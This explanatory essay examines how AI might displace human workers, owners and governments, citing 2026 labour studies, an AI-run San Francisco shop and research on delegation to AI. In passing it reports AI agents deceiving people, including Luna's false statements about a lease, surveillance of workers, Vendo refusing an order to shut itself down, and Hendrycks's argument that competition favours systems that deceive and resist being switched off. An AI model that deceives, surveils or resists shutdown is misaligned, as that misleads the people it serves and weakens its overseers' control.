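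The usual reply to fears of mass unemployment is the theory of comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. In his example, Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, yet both countries gained if Portugal made the wine and England the cloth. The same reasoning applies if an AI can do, in one hour, either contract work that would take a person four hours or boiler work that would take a person an hour and a quarter. As long as AI-hours are scarce, it makes economic sense to use AI for the contracts and hire a person for the boilers, even though AI is better at both.

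By this argument, people could still find work in an economy where AI did everything better, but the work might not pay enough to live on. The boiler inspector's skill and comparative advantage are the same whether an hour of AI work costs $40 or $2, but working full-time she could earn at most $66,560 a year in the first case and $3,328 in the second. If she needs $15 an hour for food and rent, she can earn that at the $40 price in any task where AI is less than about 2.7 times as productive as she is. At the $2 price, she would have to be 7.5 times as productive as the AI.

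Much therefore depends on how scarce AI-hours remain. If demand for AI work grows faster than companies can build chips, robots and power stations, the price of an AI-hour stays high and people can charge more for their own work. If companies keep building as long as an AI-hour sells for more than it costs to supply, the price drops towards that cost. Cheap AI would also lower many other prices, so $1.60 might buy a lot of software or legal advice. It might not buy much food or housing, because both need land, and AI-run businesses could outbid people for it, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

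Comparative advantage does not guarantee people even badly paid jobs when hiring them has costs beyond wages. If a boiler inspector's work is worth $1.60 an hour, but insuring, supervising and correcting her costs $2 an hour, her employer would lose money even if she worked for free. A legal minimum wage above the value of her work would also rule out the job.

The reply also assumes that people's abilities stay the same. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, questions this in a deliberately pessimistic scenario in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He suggests that people competing with AI may put less effort into learning new skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. If this made boiler inspectors half as productive, *k* would rise from 1.25 to 2.5. At $40 an AI-hour, the most they could earn would fall from $32 to $16, even if AI did not improve.

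The ceiling applies only to tasks that AI also performs, and some customers will want a human whatever the price. Few people would accept a robot priest at a funeral, for example. Borretti allows for a "relational economy" in which companies pay people to provide a human presence, and for doctors who keep their jobs mainly to bear legal liability, but considers such jobs a dead end. Drago and Laine argue that most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but that this preference creates a job only if somebody has the money, and a reason, to fund the school. Jobs that depend on other people's spare income cannot easily replace that income if it disappears.

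Formal models reach similar conclusions. Drago and Laine summarise one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages eventually collapse as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero. In another version, that share drops sharply and then stops shrinking. Wages still fall steeply, but they later recover because people can do some tasks that AI cannot. During the fall, workers could not easily tell whether wages would recover, because that depends on whether some tasks stay beyond AI for good.

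The researcher Matthew Barnett gives three reasons why wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. First, AI could expand the workforce much faster than anyone can build the equipment that workers use. In a textbook economy where a third of income goes to capital, a workforce a hundred times larger with the same equipment would earn about 78% less per hour. Building a hundred times as much equipment would reverse that fall. Second, nobody can expand the supply of land to match, so landowners would take a growing share of what everyone else produced, as they did in farming societies before industrialisation. Third, AI systems can keep getting cheaper to run, while people still have to eat, so competition can push pay below what a human worker can live on.

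Much more optimistic models of economic growth can be consistent with all of this. Carvalho cites one by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which AI takes over the production of ideas and average income becomes infinite within a finite time. Average income could grow this way even if most people earned nothing.

### What the labour market showed in 2026

Pyramid replacement would appear first as a fall in junior hiring, with few layoffs and little change for older staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found roughly this pattern in the United States. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by how far language models could automate their tasks.

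The study found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the economy. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the 19% does not mean that AI had eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs.

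Two further findings fit an explanation based on AI. First, employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Second, the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly to support their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced staff. Base pay had not adjusted in the same way, so it provides no evidence that AI was already lowering the pay workers could command. But firms rarely cut existing employees' salaries, and may find it easier to stop recruiting.

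Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they account for education, some of it emerged before ChatGPT was released, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

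French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people in their twenties. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The study also found that fewer contracts were ending, which helps explain how total employment could hold steady.

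US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who considered the economy at or very near full employment. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in the same month.

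In June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, judged that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect because too little time had passed and firms' use of it was still modest. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

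The figures for 2026 rule out a general displacement of workers so far, but they do not show what would happen if AI became able to do every job. The clearest risk they reveal is to people's chances of promotion. A company that recruits few 23-year-olds today will have few experienced 40-year-olds to promote later, however secure its current managers feel. Companies could still avoid this shortage by recruiting and training people differently.

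### Whether owners would stay on top

Lower wages leave a larger share of income for whoever owns the AI systems, the land and the factories. Drago and Laine expect ownership to matter more than ever. Exceptional talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present, because an investor has to recognise a brilliant engineer, outbid other investors, and offer her a project she believes in. An AI engineer removes these difficulties, because anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of it. Money would buy results more reliably, while people without money would lose their main way of earning it. On this view, the families who were rich when AI replaced labour could stay rich indefinitely. Humans would still be at the top of the hierarchy, but as an oligarchy that almost no one else could join.

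Borretti thinks the owners would lose their position next. Old aristocracies at least supplied army officers, but owners in an automated economy would neither run the companies nor fight the wars, and their wealth would consist of claims that the state had agreed to enforce. Borretti imagines a war in which the state demands their planes and factories, the owners sue, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. The AI chief executive of Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, continues building missiles under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

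An obvious objection is that countries which respect property do better than countries which confiscate it. Borretti answers that this is because confiscation discourages the people who create wealth, whereas an obedient AI would work just as hard for its new owner. If AI did all the work, that would remove one of the best practical arguments for property rights, but it would not give a government a reason to attack them. A government could have no need of shareholders and still gain nothing by ruining them, particularly when much of the electorate owns shares through pension funds.

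Wartime history is mixed on this point. During the Second World War, Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers, which Carvalho cites to show how far governments direct industry in an emergency. But the Ford family still owned the company afterwards. Borretti could reply that the government needed Ford's managers and engineers then, but would not need their successors.

Carvalho expects the owners of AI companies and the state to become closely tied. In his scenario, governments worried about foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, which the companies use to absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They then become partners of the security services. The companies could paralyse a disfavoured firm or a whole country by withholding their systems, as a national strike would. The scenario depends on the leading companies staying well ahead, and Carvalho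 acknowledges that his argument would be weaker if competitors could catch up cheaply.

Borretti's second step also contributes less to the transfer of ownership to AI than its place in the sequence suggests, because when the generals take Raytheon's shares, ownership passes from some humans to others. So far AI has gained only the daily running of the company, which it could have gained without any confiscation. An heir who keeps every share but leaves every decision to AI advisers, like the twelve owners' grandchildren, still loses control.

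AI systems could replace humans as owners only if they held assets themselves, which the law does not allow today. Either legislators would have to give AI systems the right to own property, or people would have to create companies and trusts that serve an AI's purposes and have no human beneficiary. AI systems could then overtake human owners just by saving more.

Suppose that humans own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%. Both groups earn the same yearly return, *g*. AI systems reinvest all of it, while humans consume a share *c* of their wealth each year. AI wealth then grows at the rate *g* and human wealth at *g* − *c*. After *t* years the ratio of human to AI wealth is

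99 × e^(−*ct*),

where e is about 2.718. The return has cancelled out, so a booming economy would not protect the human lead. The two groups are level when this expression equals 1, which happens after ln(99)/*c* years. That is about 153 years if humans consume 3% of their wealth a year, and 46 years if they consume 10%.

People could grow much richer while AI's wealth caught up with theirs. If human wealth earned 5% a year and people consumed 3% of it, they would have about 21 times their starting wealth by the time AI owned as much as they did. If they consumed 10%, they would be drawing down their capital and would have only a tenth of it left when AI caught up.

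The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If AI systems earned returns two percentage points higher than humans did, humans' lead would last about 92 years instead of 153. If AI systems had to spend 1% of their wealth each year on taxes or other costs that added nothing to their holdings, it would last about 230 years. People who still earned wages could also add savings from them. The calculation treats humanity as one household, but very rich families consume only a tiny part of what they own. A dynasty that spent 0.5% of its wealth a year would keep its lead over a similar AI fund for more than nine centuries.

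The arithmetic therefore supports Drago and Laine on ownership, at least for careful heirs. Saving alone would take generations to move most wealth to AI, and taxing AI-held wealth at the rate at which humans consume their own would prevent that shift. Control could pass to AI much sooner, because an owner can hand over the management of a fortune within a day.

### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

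Most people own too little to live on, so if their wages fell they would depend on the state, whose reasons for looking after them could weaken at the same time. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse". Schools, roads, fair courts and a free press bring a return to governments that rely on taxes from people's work. If the money came from AI companies instead, governments would get a better return from spending on data centres than from spending on children.

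The name comes from the resource curse: countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government funded by such wealth needs only enough workers to get the oil or copper to a port.

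The resource curse does not affect every resource-rich country. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor at the start of the 1970s, and the same autocrats ruled them for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and the president's small circle kept the money.

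Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared their people placated them with public services, which is how most of the Gulf monarchies came to have generous welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still have this effect under AI, because a government with automated surveillance could detect nearly every plot and use cheap armed drones to defeat any uprising it missed. Carvalho argues that richer countries built unemployment insurance, pensions and public healthcare to head off socialist revolution. If that is why those benefits exist, a government safe from revolution has less reason to keep them.

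Norway avoided the resource curse, and its state oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Other democracies have avoided it too. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

AI differs from oil in several ways that weaken the comparison, and some of them make AI look worse. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has been trying to do so, and has loosened some restrictions on women in the process. AI would not run out, and it could also staff the armies and ministries that oil states still need people to fill.

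Other differences are more hopeful. A small group can seize and guard an oil well, but software can be copied. Citizens with capable AI systems of their own would be harder to exclude from the proceeds, though they would still need computing power to run those systems. Supporting people could also become very cheap. If AI multiplied a country's output by a hundred and prices stayed the same, giving every citizen today's average income would take 1% of that output. Drago and Laine worry that a country paying its citizens an income could fall behind rivals that paid theirs nothing. At 1% of output, the handicap would be small, though a government fighting a long war might still resent the expense.

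They also suggest checking whether the curse is taking hold by looking at where governments get their money. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would look more like the oil producers. Norway and Saudi Arabia govern very differently, though, so the measure shows a government's dependence but not how it behaves.

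Borretti argues that companies could stay in business even if people had no wages to spend, because a government can keep money moving by buying missiles. The payment passes from the arms manufacturer to smelters, mines and haulage firms, all staffed by AI, and the government taxes each transaction. Those taxes could fund welfare payments, which the unemployed would spend on food and rent, but the system would run without those payments. Drago and Laine point out that states want territory and the very rich may want cities on Mars, so much of the economy could end up serving purposes that don't involve ordinary consumers.

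The shift from bronze to iron weapons is a precedent for technology changing how much rulers need ordinary people. Drago and Laine take the example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by McInnes and colleagues of competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry replaced the charioteers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. On this account, AI weapons would resemble bronze, because a few people with enough money could field an army. However, a pattern from the distant past is suggestive at best, and cheap drones could favour insurgents as easily as governments.

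In Borretti's last step, AI takes over from the people at the head of the state. Human leaders sleep, know a fraction of what their AI systems know and take longer to decide. If a country came under attack, its AI could organise a counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. States that cut humans out of such decisions would defeat those that did not, until the remaining leaders only chose from options their AI systems had drawn up. This argument is strongest where seconds matter. Much of what governments do, such as setting a pension age, does not require acting faster than an enemy, and a country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can take a few hours to answer even a nuclear attack.

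Borretti also considers the objection that a society of humans and AI systems might outperform one run by AI alone, since democracies have usually outcompeted dictatorships. Borretti replies that those contests were among humans of similar ability, and that a democracy of apes would lose to a human dictatorship. This comparison assumes an enormous gap in intelligence. Before the gap grew that wide, a state that kept people involved might do better because they caught its AI systems' mistakes.

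Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects more generally that "permanent underclass" arguments treat law and democracy as merely serving capital. Borretti's essay is open to this objection because it describes property rights as lasting only as long as the state finds them convenient. Drago and Laine are more careful. They accept that cultures and institutions strongly resist change, and claim only that material incentives prevail in the long run.

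Pensions are a good test of Krier's point. Retired people produce little that a treasury can tax, and no government needs them in its army. On a strict reading of the intelligence curse, states invest only in people who bring a return, so pensioners should be destitute. Yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and the law entitles them to the money. But pensioners also have working children who expect to retire one day, and the officials and police who would have to enforce a cut have parents of their own. No democracy has yet existed in which the whole electorate lived as pensioners do and machines carried out the government's orders. Votes might protect people there too, provided the machines obeyed whoever won the election.

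## How decisions pass from people to AI

AI systems that obeyed an elected government could still end up making most of its decisions. People usually hand over decisions a few at a time, each time for a sensible reason, so power can shift without anyone announcing it.

A hypothetical bank officer decides on loans to small businesses. At first an AI system reads each application and recommends an answer, which she compares with her own. Within a year she finds that the two nearly always agree, and that the system is often right when they don't, so she begins with its recommendation and looks for reasons to depart from it. The bank notices that she works faster and gives her four times as many applications. She no longer has time to read the accounts behind each one, so she relies on the system's summary. Eventually she approves most recommendations without opening the summary. Ten years later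 she still signs every loan, as the law requires, but she could not judge a set of accounts without retraining, and her younger colleagues never learned how.

### When checking stops paying

The bank may have good financial reasons for each of these steps. Suppose that a proper check takes the officer 20 minutes and costs $20 of her time, and that a bad recommendation costs the bank $1,000 on average if nobody catches it. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and she catches a share *d* of its errors when she checks, each check saves the bank an average of

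*p* × *d* × $1,000.

Suppose a bank spends $20 to have an employee check each decision an AI system makes. Each uncaught error costs the bank $1,000, and the employee catches half the errors. Checking then saves the bank money only if the system is wrong more than 4% of the time. If the error rate falls to 2%, each check prevents an average of $10 in losses, which is less than the check costs.

Lost skill makes the change hard to undo. Suppose that after years of signing without checking, the officer would catch only a fifth of the errors. Checking would then be worth its cost only if the error rate were above 10%. If a recession made old lending patterns unreliable and pushed the error rate up to 7%, a bank with practised officers would gain by bringing back the checks, which would save $35 each. At a bank whose officers had lost the skill, each check would save only $14, which is less than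 it costs. That bank would have a reason to continue without checks even though its system was making more than three times as many mistakes as before.

The result also depends on the stakes. If a single mistake costs $1 million, a practised officer's check is worth paying for even when the system errs only once in 25,000 cases. People will therefore probably delegate routine decisions long before rare and dangerous ones, except where there is no time to check.

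Medicine offers some evidence that skill can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so something besides lost skill may explain part of the drop.

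### How often people overrule AI

If the bank officer rarely overrules the system, she may have stopped thinking about its decisions, or the system may nearly always be right. To tell which, researchers need cases where they know the system is wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had set to answer some of the puzzles wrongly. People with access to the chatbot were more accurate than people working alone by 25 percentage points when it was right, and less accurate by 15 points when it was wrong. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. The puzzles tempted people into quick wrong answers, and little depended on the result, so an experienced loan officer might resist bad advice better. But she would also have a backlog, which could leave her less time to check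 the advice.

Programmers show a different pattern. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The agent asks permission before it acts unless the user turns on automatic approval. New users turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent about 750 times turned it on in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. They were arguably supervising better than beginners, although a count of approvals alone would have made them look like the bank officer. Programmers can supervise this way because they often find out within minutes whether code works, whereas a bad loan may take years to fail.

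In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest study of deference in everyday life, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt values that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher in personal matters such as relationships. Some users apparently sent messages written by Claude, unchanged, to partners or relatives. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects, and such conversations became more common over time.

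The study measured potential harm because the researchers could not follow users after the chat ended. Asking a chatbot for personal advice, such as how to apologise to a sister, also does not lower a person's social rank. The ratings are more worrying as evidence about displacement. If people enjoy the conversations in which they give up the most judgement, companies that train chatbots to please users will tend to encourage the habit, and users will not complain.

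### Whether competition rewards delegation

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave an early and influential argument that even a careful bank that kept its officers in practice, whatever the cost, would not last. In his story, companies at first check their AI systems' work closely. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency." Instructions also become vaguer, as a company that used to describe each advertisement in detail finds it cheaper to ask for a new campaign like the last one. For such open-ended tasks, the systems need bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse these changes lose out to those that accept them.

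Hendrycks offered the story as speculation, but its reasoning applies more generally. Natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold: members of a population vary, they keep their traits or pass them on, and some traits help their holders spread. For selection to favor delegation, firms must differ in how much they leave to AI, they must keep or copy the practice, and those that delegate more must do better as a result.

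Each condition can fail. Firms will not vary much if the law reserves certain decisions for people, or if they all buy the same system with the same settings. They may not retain the practice if a scandal or lawsuit leads them to bring their managers back. Delegation gives no advantage where AI still manages worse than people do, or where customers and insurers pay more for human oversight. Competition is also weak in some institutions that matter a great deal for rank, such as supreme courts, which have no rivals that can take their cases by deciding them faster, and tax offices, which do not go bankrupt.

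Delegation would also spread slowly if it spread only because firms that delegate grow faster. If firms that delegate heavily made up 10% of an industry and grew five percentage points a year faster than the rest, they would need about 88 years to reach 90% of it. With a 20-point advantage, they would need 22 years. Imitation is much faster, because a board can copy a rival within months. But boards copy what they believe to be successful, so delegation could spread quickly through an industry without bringing any advantage, or stall after a few well-publicised failures even where it was advantageous.

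Hendrycks also argues that competition favours less scrupulous AI systems. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so he expects the second to win more business and its makers to copy it. Successful systems would come to deceive people and resist being switched off. How far this holds depends on how quickly buyers discover misconduct. A company sees its profits every quarter but may not learn for years that its AI system broke the law to earn them. Where misconduct comes to light quickly, selection should favour honest systems.

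The argument about delegation does not depend on this second claim. Even if the bank officer's system were completely honest, she would still have forgotten how to read a set of accounts.

### A shop with an AI manager

The powers that Hendrycks listed in 2023 have since been given to an AI on a small scale. On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and works by email and telephone.

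Andon Labs had reason to expect trouble from its AI agents. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described agents that handled small tasks well but planned badly and put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One sold credits for its "happy hour" discount, in effect borrowing from its customers on very bad terms. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

Luna, an AI store manager, made similar errors early on. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes the shop in April as having empty front windows, no sign, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Other errors affected people directly. According to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an AI incident database entry based on news reports from that month, Luna tried to hire someone in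 Afghanistan, made false statements about signing a lease and ordering products, and monitored its employees. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from 13 days after the opening, is more positive and mentions growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club.

Luna first hired two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though the company added "For now." By August, Luna had hired three people, one of them part-time (Pirate Wires, 2026).

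That month the shop became famous for dismissing one of its employees. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented it as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and forgotten it, though it did issue warnings and arrange extra training. Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna proposed a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it agreed to a dismissal only after further prompting, including a reminder that it had already given warnings. People at the company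 then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, since Luna thought the employee should hear the news in a conversation.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. That may be true, but the dismissal is weak evidence of how AI systems use power over workers, because the company raised the question, supplied the missing facts and made the final decision.

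The staff do not seem to feel ruled. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects interviews in which a clerk calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. He also sometimes ignores its orders to check something in the back, because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, mistaking it for a stray coaster. He says "it's almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist.

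By September the shop was failing as a business. Its sales brought in less than the AI cost to run, and $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers, and had to order a drink from Luna by telephone while the clerk stood at the counter. By 2 December Luna was running on a newer model. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the shop's tablet displaying the name Claude Fable 5.2 and the figure $26,247.21. The screen doesn't show whether this is the remaining money or something else, such as total sales.

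Andon Market does not fully meet any of the three tests of displacement. Luna makes many of the shop's decisions, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reasonably compares its role to a chief executive's. But the first test concerns what happens when people and the AI disagree. In those cases, the clerk stays on the shop floor and Andon Labs makes the final decision. The shop falls short even more clearly on ownership, because Luna can only spend the company's money, though it claimed to "own and operate" the shop when a Sherwood News reporter telephoned.

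Of the tests, Andon Market comes closest to meeting the one on whether a human can rise. The clerk cannot become the manager however well he does his job, because the experiment exists to have an AI manager. He can still leave for a shop with a human manager or start his own. If most shops followed Andon Market's example, he would lose the first option, and people like him would lose a first chance at promotion.

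Andon Labs wants more businesses to try the arrangement. In September it announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company, as a research preview with a waiting list. Petersson estimates that AI could already replace people in a vending-machine business, and could at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five. These are guesses, and Petersson sells such systems. His own shop, a simpler business than Walmart, had not become profitable under its AI manager.

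### Software that hires people

Luna hires people for a physical shop, but AI agents can also hire strangers by the hour on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Its founders designed it so that agents could get tasks done in the physical world. An agent can search for workers by skill, place and hourly rate, book one, and pay through an account that holds the money until the job is complete. Semafor lists requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to play exhibition badminton for $100. An agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more.

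To measure how common this was, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Each listing carried an identifier showing how the poster had connected to the site. People using a web browser had posted 204. The other 99, or 32.7%, had come through software: 52 through the site's programming interface and 47 through a standard connection that lets AI systems use outside tools.

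The 99 listings are not necessarily the work of independent AI agents. A person can post through a programming interface, and an agent connected to the site may be following its user's detailed instructions. But software can also operate a web browser, so the true share of automated listings may be higher. The workers have no better way to tell, because the site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software.

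Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, though very few of them can have found work there.

| RentAHuman, February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers | 539,000 |
| Applications for the listed jobs | 50,953 |
| Places for workers in those jobs | 12,049 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed listings that recorded a worker | 2 |

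The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total because a single listing can offer hundreds. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown fits only if the figure of 295 counts filled places, since nine listings account for 194 of them, though at one point they describe it as the number of filled or partly filled listings. On that reading, employers had filled about 2.4% of the places and received about 173 applications for each one filled. Half the listings paid $25 or less per worker. One of the researchers applied for a small online task, did it and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid.

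The site therefore provides better evidence that people will work for software than that software needs workers. Half a million sign-ups in two weeks suggest that many people are willing to take orders from a machine, at least when signing up is free and the job is short. Someone who wants $25 may care little about the employer's rank. But a person or company funds each account, and workers can ignore jobs they dislike.

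### Colleagues who treat the agent as an intern

Workers with secure jobs are less accommodating. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that a large technology company had placed in more than 20 of its teams. Over five months the agent joined group chats, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings, summarised discussions and sometimes commented on how people spoke to one another. It could act on request or on its own initiative. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, mostly software engineers.

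Several people who worked with the agent resented any attempt by it to direct people. One said that some colleagues "don't really like getting told what to do by an agent", and another used the word "babysat". They placed it near the bottom of the team, calling it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". They had grounds for this view, because the agent treated old notes as settled policy and once left so many mistaken comments in shared documents that they took many developers away from their work the next morning. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 separate fault reports, apparently because it could not tell an executive from the person who fixes bugs.

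Some people still accepted correction from the agent. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback privately in future. Impressed, he shared the message with the group. In another channel, with 1,500 members, the agent asked two people who were dominating the discussion to move it elsewhere, and a colleague thought it had "acted very nicely". The agent also influenced people without giving orders. If it suggested a meeting between two colleagues who were happily arguing in the chat, somebody had to awkwardly decline a meeting that neither had asked for.

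The researchers chose interviewees with a mixture of good and bad opinions of the agent, so the study cannot show how common each reaction was. Some of the agent's developers co-authored the study, although they had no part in the interviews or the analysis. People's resistance generally took the form of wanting the agent to earn its independence step by step, as a new employee would. An agent that stopped making an intern's mistakes would satisfy that condition. One interviewee had already wondered whether the usual rule against interrupting should apply to agents that "always have the right answer".

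People therefore insisted on human authority partly because they judged the systems not competent enough, and better systems could change their minds. Other objections would remain no matter how much the systems improved. One person said that working relationships mean something because a colleague can reject you, which the agent could not do. Another did not want the agent's praise, however well it worked. These people would refuse the agent as a friend, but their reasons do not obviously rule it out as a boss.

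### Giving orders and holding authority

Authority over others includes the power to decide who gives the orders and to overrule those orders. A satnav gives drivers instructions but doesn't govern them, because it lacks this power. Luna, an AI, directs a clerk, but Andon Labs can change its instructions, reverse its decisions or switch it off. Luna is therefore a manager rather than a ruler, however well it does the job.

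Petersson expects senior executives at large companies to keep their jobs but have few people left working under them. AI would fill the middle of the hierarchy, and the people at the top would command more than their predecessors did. A clerk in such a company could lose all chance of promotion even if no AI system reached the top.

An AI system does not become a ruler just by refusing an order. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and Lichtenberg reports that it refused. A cashier would also refuse if a customer told her to go home and let him run the till. Vendo would have challenged human authority if it had refused the same order from Andon Labs, or had stopped the company from carrying it out.

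But the power to switch a system off gives its owner control only to the extent that the owner can do without it. Andon Labs could shut Luna down tonight. The staff would keep their wages, the clerk already partly runs the shop, and the company might lose less money. A haulage firm would be in a different position if an AI system had chosen its suppliers, negotiated its contracts and planned its routes for ten years, and no employee had done any of this work. The owners would have the same legal right to shut the system down, but the lorries would stop if they did. They could not credibly threaten to replace the system with people, though they would keep real authority if a rival product could take over within a week.

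Petersson advises companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business to find out how close the AI is to replacing them. A company could learn as much by switching its AI systems off for a week. If it kept trading, it would know that its managers were still in charge.

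## How AI judges treat people and machines

When AI systems decide whom to hire, what to buy or which research to publish, people's rank depends partly on how those systems judge them. Luna, the AI shop manager, chose only a handful of staff, but many employers already use language models to screen job applications. If the models slightly preferred machine-written text, humans as a group could lose status without anyone intending to exclude them.

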